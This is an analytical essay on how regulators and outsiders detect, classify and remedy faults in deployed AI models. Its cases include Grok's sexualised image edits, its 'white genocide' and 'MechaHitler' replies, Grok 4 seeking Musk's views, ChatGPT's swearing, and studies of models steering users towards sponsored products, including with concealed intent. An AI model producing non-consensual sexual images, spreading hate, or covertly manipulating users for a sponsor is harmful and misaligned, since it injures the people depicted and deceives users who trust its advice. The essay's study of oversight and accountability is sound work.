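On 9 January Grok's account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. Subscribers have card details on file, so in theory someone could identify those who misused the feature (Fortune, 2026). The restriction meant fewer people could make the images, but it did not change what Grok would make for those who paid.

According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X then went further and promised that Grok's account on X would no longer let users in any country, paying or not, edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The promise applied to the public account, where most outsiders had seen the images.

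Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok, and Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The reporters gave Grok photographs of fully clothed people, including colleagues and friends, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In some prompts, they said that the person had not consented.

TechStory reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round. In 31 of those cases the reporters had described the person as particularly vulnerable, for example as a survivor of abuse, and in 17 they had said that the image would be used to degrade the person. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests in a second round. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference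 could be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so developers evidently knew how to build a system that did better.

The patch did affect public output. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters report, says that the public account was no longer producing the images in the same volume, but the private chatbot still made them when asked. A regulator that looked only at X's public posts would have seen a great improvement and could easily have concluded that the problem was nearly over.

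The reporters needed only the access any user has, and they found the gap within weeks of the announcement. The gravest part of the complaint concerned photographs of children, and the reporters could not lawfully have run the same test with those.

Governments responded quickly in public. The UK Home Office said it would outlaw "nudification" tools, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, began investigating X in January but had not reached even a provisional decision by mid-October.

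Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information. According to its October update, it has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users can report it, and how X decided what to do about the reports. X could improve on all of these platform duties while Grok still produced the images in private. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must give its provisional reasons and let X respond before making a final decision.

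The investigation has still brought changes. Ofcom found that some X users could see pornography without proving they were adults, and X closed the gap. After talks with Ofcom, SpaceXAI also stopped British users from viewing, generating or sharing pornography through Grok's image tools, and barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations (Tabahriti, *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent*). Ofcom got these restrictions months sooner than if it had waited for a final ruling.

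The same update describes a separate agreement with X that sets numerical targets. In May, X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X sends Ofcom its figures every quarter, and Ofcom will compare them with its own tests. X's first report met both targets, but Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively X takes illegal material down. The targets measure how quickly X reviews reports, so X can meet them and still wrongly leave illegal posts up. Requiring Grok to filter every image request without specifying how many harmful requests the filter must stop would be an equivalent mistake.

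Fable 5 went offline worldwide over a jailbreak that many experts considered minor, while Grok kept running after Reuters showed that it complied with three-quarters of the test prompts. The authorities and laws differed, but the contrast suggests that the remedy depended less on how severe the fault was than on which powers an authority had and how willing it was to use them.

### Tesla's recall by software update

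Road-safety regulators have more practice at supervising repairs. Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent more than two years investigating crashes in which drivers apparently had not done so. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, though it did not accept the agency's analysis.

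Tesla sent the cars a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. In an American recall, the manufacturer proposes the repair, and NHTSA doesn't have to approve it first.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It immediately opened another into whether the update was adequate. Updated cars had crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

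In a letter to Tesla that May, NHTSA listed 20 crashes involving updated cars. Even a good update would not prevent every crash, so 20 crashes among two million cars do not prove that this one failed. The agency needed to know how often drivers stopped paying attention before and after the update, so it asked Tesla for the data. The inquiry was still open in 2025, more than a year after it began.

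In this case, the repair reached the public before it was tested. An over-the-air update can reach nearly every car within weeks, which is a great advantage over an ordinary recall, but a high completion rate shows only that the cars have the new software. NHTSA could at least notice possible failures, partly because manufacturers must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. If the bank's assistant kept refusing refunds, the bank's regulator might not find out unless customers knew the policy well enough to complain.

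### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has sometimes demanded more than a repair. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms built with those pictures, as well as certain photographs and face data. In 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to stop using such systems for security for five years, delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same.

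A regulator that orders a model deleted avoids the hardest parts of supervising a patch. The FTC did not have to decide how accurate Everalbum's models should be or test whether a repair had worked.

Deletion still has to be verified. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in writing, but a regulator cannot easily tell from such a statement whether an engineer kept a backup or the company used the old model to help train a new one. The risk of punishment deters lying, but proving a lie would probably take an inspection or a whistleblower.

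Deletion suits cases where the company should never have had the training data, because it takes away what the company gained by using that data. It would be a poor remedy for the bank's refund error. To fix a misstatement of one bank's policy, the developer would have to destroy a model that thousands of other businesses use.

Authorities can also require a company to switch off the faulty feature and leave the rest running. In January, an authority with the necessary powers could have required xAI to disable the editing of real people's photographs, in public and in private, until Grok passed an agreed test. People could have kept using Grok to write emails or draw cartoons, and xAI would have had a strong reason to finish the repair.

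### Keeping the standard and the test out of the developer's hands

Speed is the best reason to accept a patch. Anthropic built its new filter and returned Fable 5 to service in less than three weeks, while Ofcom's investigation of X has taken more than nine months. Withdrawing a model also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Axios reports that the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 weakened the cyber defences of US allies, and some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

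The developer usually has to make the repair, since it has the weights, the filters and the engineers. Regulators may also lack the staff to do much themselves. Transformer reports that the US agency CAISI has less than a third of the staff and just over a sixth of the funding of the UK's AI Security Institute.

A developer that defines the fault, fixes it and reports the result can declare success by its own standard. X chose to restrict Grok's public account, but Grok kept producing the images in private. Tesla designed a remedy that drivers could partly reverse. Neither company need have acted in bad faith, since each had an interest in defining the problem narrowly. A narrow fault is cheaper to fix, and the fix disturbs fewer users.

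The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the US government publish its criteria for restricting a deployed model, including how severe a bug must be to count as an emergency. CAISI would do the testing, and the export-control office could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. Before issuing an emergency order, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm, which would reach the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

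The expiry date would have made no difference to Fable 5, because the model was back within 30 days. The written finding could have helped a great deal, since Anthropic would have known what to repair and outsiders could have judged whether the order was justified. The Atlantic Council article itself points out a weakness in the proposal, which is that companies may stop telling CAISI about faults if doing so can lead to a suspension. It therefore recommends that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

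A regulator could publish the pass mark and the score but keep the test prompts secret. A developer that knew the prompts could train its filter to pass them, and a published jailbreak would help attackers. Testing for some faults would take few resources, as Reuters showed with nine reporters and 98 prompts. That was enough to expose a filter that failed three times out of four, but far too few prompts to confirm that a repaired filter hardly ever fails.

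## Telling a bug from intended behaviour

A bug is behaviour the developer did not intend. The Reuters reporters could show that Grok complied with most of their requests, but not whether xAI had wanted it to. The difference matters to regulators because a developer that made a mistake will usually help to fix it, while one that wanted the behaviour and hid it may bring it back in a form that is harder to spot.

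Examining a model's weights is not enough to tell a bug from intended behaviour. Two developers could, by an unlikely coincidence, produce identical weights files for models that tell the bank's customers overdraft fees are never refundable. If one developer trained its model to discourage claims, and the other tried and failed to teach its model the real refund policy, only the second has a bug. Because the files are identical, even a perfect reading of them could not reveal which developer that was.

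Weights can still give hints about whether a behaviour was intended. A model that misstates the refund policy only when a customer mentions one particular bank looks more deliberate than a model that gets every refund question wrong. But odd, specific behaviour can also arise by accident, as in OpenAI's goblin case.

A developer's staff may want different things, so "intended" has to mean something like "approved by the people with authority over the model's behaviour". Otherwise an employee's secret edit would count as intended, because the employee meant to make it.

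### Six explanations for one answer

| Case | Example at the bank | Is it a bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Specified and achieved | The written policy is to refuse all refunds, and the assistant says so | No |
| Specified but not achieved | The policy allows one refund a year, but the assistant denies it | Yes |
| Unforeseen | The assistant starts comparing debts to goblins, which no rule mentions | Yes, if the bank would have forbidden it |
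| Known and tolerated | Tests find that the assistant denies refunds in Polish, and the bank launches it anyway | It began as one, but leaving it in place was a choice |
| Inserted without authority | An employee adds "never offer refunds" to the prompt and bypasses review | Yes for the bank, though the employee got what he wanted |
| Intended and concealed | Managers have the assistant deny refunds while the bank advertises them | No |

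In five of these cases, a customer could read exactly the same sentence on her screen.

A behaviour can move from one category to another. OpenAI did not foresee the goblins, but tolerated them for a while after first noticing them. The flattering GPT-4o update is harder to classify, because some testers had sensed before the release that something was off.

### The evidence, and how it misleads

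| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A specification dated before the event | What the developer claimed to want before anyone complained | It may omit the point, or be vague enough to fit either behaviour |
| Change logs | Who changed what, and when | Someone may have bypassed the log, and two changes on one day can look like cause and effect |
| Training data and reward settings | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | A reward can teach something its designer never wanted |
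| Internal test results | Whether the developer saw the behaviour before release | If no test exists, perhaps nobody thought of it, or perhaps somebody preferred not to look |
| What staff knew, and when | Whether the developer tolerated the behaviour | One engineer's message doesn't prove that managers knew, and careful people avoid writing things down |
| Who benefited | Whether anybody had a motive | Accidents can be profitable, and deliberate acts can backfire |
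| Speed of the fix | Whether the developer wanted the behaviour gone | Embarrassment can produce a quick fix, and technical difficulty a slow one |

A specification dated before a complaint is especially useful because the developer cannot have written it to suit that complaint. But OpenAI (2025) warns that the public version of its Model Spec may omit details, though it says this version is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends.

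An episode in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* shows that a company's apparent motive and the speed of its fix can mislead outsiders about whether a change was intended. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally reduced the time at a third setting, Extended, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. Users could not tell which of the three reductions was a mistake. The mistake lasted 25 days and probably saved OpenAI money, since shorter reasoning generally costs less to run, so a suspicious outsider could easily have called it deliberate.

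In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI may have acted faster simply because the monitoring alerted it.

The developer holds most of these records and chooses which to publish. An explanation that damages the company, such as an admission that managers ignored a warning, deserves more weight than one that blames a single employee. xAI gave the second kind of explanation in May 2025.

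### Grok and "white genocide"

Early on 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's X account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to the statement quoted by Gizmodo, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts.

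If that is right, an employee inserted the behaviour without authority. Grok's replies fit this account fairly well. They kept returning to one subject whatever people asked, as a blunt instruction in a prompt might make them do, and a company trying to spread a message discreetly would hardly have been so obvious.

The evidence about motive is less favourable to xAI. Space Daily notes that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had publicly accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". The edit therefore matched the owner's stated views. An employee might have made it because they shared those views or wanted to please Musk, or equally because they wanted to embarrass him. No public evidence shows that Musk asked for the change.

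Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. This is weak evidence too, because a model may invent a plausible explanation instead of repeating its prompt accurately. Even an accurate repetition wouldn't show who wrote or approved the instruction.

Outsiders could verify what Grok posted, roughly when the replies began, and that they stopped. They had to rely partly on screenshots, because Grok began deleting replies after a backlash. They could not check who had edited the prompt or whether anyone senior knew. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. An auditor would have needed the edit itself, the login used to make it and the records of the review process that was bypassed.

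xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Two such changes in about three months suggest poor control over the prompt, whoever was responsible. The company promised more checks on employees, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where IT-Online reports that the public would be able to review every change.

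### Grok's antisemitic posts

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI gave a much more detailed explanation this time, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to Grok's account, and the update brought back old instructions that the company had stopped using. They were live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and then stopped the account from replying.

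xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three instructions. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI said that together these led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

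On this account, two mistakes combined. Somebody had earlier written the lines on purpose, presumably without wanting praise for Hitler, and somebody else brought them back by accident. Grok was partly following the old lines, so the instruction was deliberate but its effect was unforeseen. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said one reason prompts can go wrong like this is that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

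NPR reported on 9 July that xAI had removed a directive from Grok's prompt the day before. The directive, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, was part of the current prompt and isn't among the three lines xAI later blamed. Removing it may have been a sensible precaution while engineers looked for the cause, but the directive may also have contributed to the behaviour. Musk had promoted an update to Grok only days earlier, so xAI had a reason to prefer an explanation that involved old code rather than the new version.

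Because xAI named the lines, outsiders could test part of its account. Anyone with access to the same version of Grok could send it the same threads with and without those lines and count the hateful replies. A large difference would support xAI's claim about the cause, but checking whether the lines returned by accident and were live for only 16 hours would require the company's deployment logs.

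Publishing the prompt had not solved this problem. According to xAI, the old instructions came through a separate piece of code, so someone reading the prompt on GitHub might not have seen them. If the monitoring team xAI had promised in May was already working, it evidently didn't stop the replies overnight.

### ChatGPT's swearing

OpenAI has said far less about a milder oddity. In August 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT was swearing when they hadn't asked it to. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Graham Barlow describes a chat about an anime series in which he wrote "God damn" but ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, mentions a recipe with an expletive in the quantity of sliced green onions. Nobody seems to have published a count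 of swearing in ordinary conversations, so the size of the increase is unknown.

Barlow suspected the Model Spec, which OpenAI had updated on 18 August, though he said he didn't know whether the change was deliberate. The timing doesn't support his suspicion very well. In February 2025, the spec already had a guideline to avoid swearing, with an exception for users who ask the model to talk like a realistic pirate. OpenAI's summary of the August update doesn't mention swearing, although it refers to a few small, unlisted changes. The new text also couldn't have affected ChatGPT unless OpenAI had already used it in training.

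A change of model is a more likely cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the release, dates the replacement of ChatGPT's old default model to 6 August. Jordan News reports that the swearing roughly coincided with free users' move to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI could have changed the system prompt at the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that the new weights caused the swearing.

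Outsiders could have narrowed this down by sending the same several thousand messages to the July and August versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and counting the expletives. OpenAI was still running the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work, under the same names as the August versions in ChatGPT. But the products give their models different instructions, so even a clear difference could have come from those instructions rather than the models.

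Even a perfect count would not settle whether the behaviour was intended, partly because the Model Spec is so flexible. Its rule against swearing is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule it contains, and context can override it without an explicit request. Barlow's "God damn" might count as permission, in which case ChatGPT did what OpenAI had specified, but permission is much harder to find in a recipe that uses green onions.

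In January 2026 OpenAI had openly changed an earlier model's system prompt to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The swearing may have been an unforeseen result of continuing in that direction, much like the goblins, but this is a guess. OpenAI declined to comment at the time and does not appear to have explained the swearing since. Outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers looked into it in August and decided to leave it alone, which would have turned an accident into a tolerated behaviour.

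A study by the AI analyst firm Vals is of limited help. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that 88 of the 102 models Vals assessed never swore, but that models trained after July 2026 swore more often than older ones. Almost all the swearing was in the models' reasoning, which users rarely see. Runs that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. Connor Frank, who wrote the study, suspects that developers now train models on harder tasks, where the models get stuck more often, but that wouldn't explain a rude recipe in a finished answer.

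### Asking whether the product is defective

Product liability often does not depend on what the manufacturer intended. A person injured by a product generally has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The D.C. Circuit likewise disregarded Anthropic's motive, though under a very different kind of law.

If a pharmacy's AI assistant told a patient to take twice the correct dose of a medicine and she ended up in hospital, she would not have to show whether the developer had foreseen, tolerated or wanted that answer.

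In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary that many courts follow, divides product defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states ask instead, or as well, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

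A manufacturing defect is defined much like a bug, so it raises part of the same question about intent. A court can compare a cracked bottle with the manufacturer's drawings, but with an AI model it first has to decide what counts as the design. If the design is the model specification, the wrong dose is a manufacturing defect, and the developer is liable however careful it was. If the design is the weights file, every accurate copy matches it, and almost no model could have a manufacturing defect.

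Patients would therefore probably argue that the design was defective, for example because the developer could have added a filter that checks doses. xAI's ablations are the kind of evidence that would help in such a case, because if Grok behaves well without three lines of its prompt, a prompt without them is an obvious alternative design. The antisemitic posts would rarely support a claim, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to property.

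American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. She limited the claims to defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning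 after release.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that hosts its own model could therefore be liable for a patch that makes the model dangerous, or for leaving a dangerous fault unpatched.

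Injured people can also obtain some of the developer's records. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the developer can try to rebut this. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

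These rules compensate individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, so the bank's customer could not use them to recover her £25 even if she lived in the EU.

The patient with the wrong dose might also have trouble with her claim, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. The patient would reply that her complaint is about the software that produced the answer,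 and courts have not yet decided which argument is right.

A more basic objection is that "defect" needs a standard of expected behaviour just as "bug" does. People know that a bottle shouldn't crack, but it is much less clear what they are entitled to expect from an assistant that gives a wrong dose once in 50,000 answers, particularly since pharmacists also make mistakes. A stricter filter would probably refuse more legitimate questions, so even the search for a better design depends on how much inconvenience is acceptable.

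The developer's own documents could then influence the standard of what users can reasonably expect. Claimants could quote an ambitious specification against the company that published it, so a competitor with a vaguer one would be safer. OpenAI's warning that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec might lower the standard.

The objection is correct, but a standard of safety doesn't have to come from the developer. A court can look at safety regulations, expert evidence and the performance of comparable systems. For physical injuries, a defect is easier to prove than an intention, because outsiders can measure how often several assistants recommend a dangerous dose but can't measure what xAI's staff were thinking in May 2025. A safety standard is little help with an assistant that quietly steers customers towards its developer's own services, because such an assistant may be safe.

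## Whether a company can make its model serve the company

Suppose the developer that rents its model to the bank also sells a budgeting app for £6 a month. A customer asks the bank's assistant how to avoid overdraft fees, and the assistant recommends the app, though the bank's free text alerts would do the job. The developer could have arranged this, since it trains the weights and can add instructions that rank above the bank's. From facts like these, people often conclude that whoever holds the code commands the model. That conclusion needs five premises:

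1. The company can change the model.
2. The change produces the behaviour the company wants, and little else.
3. The company has one settled interest for the model to serve.
4. No employee, customer or authority gets in the way.
5. Outsiders don't notice.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the premises affect one another. For example, a change that misses its target is also more likely to be noticed.

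The first premise is true of a model on the developer's own servers but false of a copy, such as Claude Gov, that runs on a closed network. How much the other premises matter depends on what the company is trying to do.

### Open, undisclosed and secret

| Kind | Example at the bank | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Open self-interest | The assistant discusses only the bank's own loans and says so | Everyone who reads the notice |
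| Undisclosed bias | The assistant claims to compare the whole market but favours the bank's loans | Some of the staff |
| Secret loyalty | The model looks for ways to help the developer's chief executive, whatever the bank uses it for | The executive and perhaps a few helpers |

A company can serve its own interests openly by publishing refusal policies, labelling advertising and openly promoting its own products. A developer that refuses to help with weapons is partly protecting itself from lawsuits and bad publicity, but customers can read the policy and go elsewhere. Serving the company in this way therefore doesn't depend on the fifth premise, although the company has to put up with objections.

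An undisclosed bias requires all five premises to hold only for a narrow outcome, such as which loan the assistant mentions first, whereas a secret loyalty requires them to hold in situations nobody specified in advance. In the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) suggest that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as one written into a model specification. They think secret loyalties call for technical defences, because these loyalties are meant to escape that scrutiny.

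### How well xAI could aim Grok's politics

Grok provides the best public evidence on the second premise, because Musk publicly complains about answers he dislikes and xAI then changes the prompt. When a user asked Grok in 2025 to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, the answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". According to WBUR (2025), the new answer was "low fertility rates", which matches his view.

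The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper tested such changes more systematically. Reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok using xAI's system prompts from different dates. One question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to choose. With the prompt in use by 6 July, which told it to be "politically incorrect", Grok linked the left to more violent incidents.

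By 11 July, xAI's updates to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to more than half the questions to the right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok that xAI offers businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

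The prompts clearly had an effect, mostly in the direction Musk wanted. But a third of the answers moved the other way, and Grok praised Hitler in the same week, so the company didn't have precise control. The exact shares could easily change with a different set of questions, since there were only 41, and they also depend on someone's judgement of which answers count as right-wing.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

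In July 2025, within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) describes in *Grok* how he reproduced this on his first attempt. He told Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that, before answering "Israel", it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

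When data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok a question about the same conflict, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch reporters saw the same behaviour on other controversial subjects. Grok didn't always do this, though. For one user, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine", and it didn't search for Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

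The system prompt that Willison obtained from Grok didn't mention Musk, and it told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when a user asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

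xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. The company added a line to the prompt, which Willison (2025) quotes, telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

The explanation fits the evidence from the prompt and the effect of the wording, but it doesn't show why the model had learned to reason this way. Training might have rewarded agreement with Musk, by accident or on purpose, and xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and tests. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the revised prompt included a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in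 the works". So xAI apparently saw the prompt edit as a temporary fix for a problem in the weights.

The fifth premise failed quickly because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had learned from Musk's posts in training could have given the same one-word answer without searching, and Howard would have had no citations to count.

### What would test OpenAI's promise about advertising

In early 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts to some American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and that it labels adverts and keeps them visually separate from answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the narrower promise that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers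 Will Stay Independent*.

Influence does run from the conversation to the advert. The company picks an advert using the topic of the chat, the user's past chats and earlier interactions, as Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* explains, so someone who asks for recipes may see an advert for meal kits. The promise is that nothing runs back the other way. There are several routes by which it could:

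- The advert, or the advertiser's name, could be in the text the model reads before it answers.
- A hidden instruction could tell the model to favour certain products.
- Training could reward answers that lead to clicks on adverts.

An auditor with OpenAI's logs could look for the first two in the text the model receives. The third would be harder to spot and might not break Altman's promise, because no advertiser would have paid for a particular answer. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o flattering show how such a reward could change answers without anyone choosing that result. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI uses advertising data this way.

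Outsiders could look for the effect itself. Comparing free users with users of the more expensive plans, which carry no adverts, would be simple, but the two groups may get different models. A better test would ask thousands of questions such as "Which hotel should I book in Leeds?" before and after a hotel chain starts advertising. It would then compare the change in how often ChatGPT recommends that chain with the change for similar chains that don't advertise:

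effect = (advertiser after − advertiser before) − (rivals after − rivals before)

Suppose ChatGPT recommends each chain in 10% of answers, and advertising raises the advertiser's share to 12%. Researchers would need about 7,400 answers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. A university or newspaper could collect the roughly 30,000 answers required.

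A positive result would still be open to dispute, because a chain that starts advertising on ChatGPT has probably started advertising elsewhere too, and ChatGPT may find the extra coverage when it searches the web. OpenAI could remove most of this problem by delaying some campaigns at random and letting researchers compare the answers. Even then, the test might miss a general shift towards encouraging users to buy something rather than make do with what they have.

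*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees the adverts. Whether advertising changes the model's answers is a separate question, because an advertising system could target people unfairly without affecting the answers, or affect the answers while targeting people fairly.

### When the user and the sponsor want different things

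After only a soft nudge from the operator, most of the 23 leading models in one study recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes the study and partly repeats it.

The repeat study tested ten open-source models and two of OpenAI's, and added short messages that users could send to protect themselves. The most effective message cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models, and to zero in OpenAI's. A user can do this by asking for a table, which takes about 30 tokens. The models could evidently still compare flights well enough to give good advice when a user insisted. However, most users won't insist unless they already suspect that the model favours sponsored flights.

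Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether AI models can persuade people to choose sponsored products. In two experiments, 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a conversation with one of five leading models. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books to be sponsored. When the search engine promoted those books, 22.4% of participants chose one, barely above the 20% expected by chance, compared with 61.2% when a model tried to persuade them.

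Most participants did not detect the steering, and labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, participants detected the steering less than 10% of the time. People might resist more if a model were selling them a mortgage, which is a bigger decision than choosing a book. But for a simple aim like "sell these products", the second and fifth premises both held up well. Grok's politics were harder to steer, probably because a political outlook, unlike a sales target, involves thousands of separate answers.

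### Whose interest, and who might object

A company often wants incompatible things from its model. Musk, Grok's owner, may like a chatbot that repeats his opinions, but xAI may lose sales if Grok does so, because most of its business customers would prefer one that doesn't. That may be why xAI sells them a version without the political instructions.

OpenAI has also changed its rules on where adverts can appear. At first it excluded them near health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August 2026 it was allowing some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules four times since March. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* that it was testing display adverts in October. None of this shows that ChatGPT's answers changed. But OpenAI earns money from advertisers and also needs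 users to trust ChatGPT, and it can change how it balances the two whenever it likes.

One faction may be enough to bias a divided company's model. In February 2025, a change to Grok's prompt shielded Musk from claims that he spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that reviewers had missed the change, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). If he was right, the change made the model serve the owner even though the company had not decided that it should.

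The fourth premise is weakest where people have alternatives. Business Standard notes that Anthropic has said it will keep Claude free of advertising, so a user who distrusts ChatGPT's adverts could use Claude instead. Employees can refuse to build something, or tell a journalist about it. A regulator can intervene, though Ofcom's long investigation of X shows that this can be slow.

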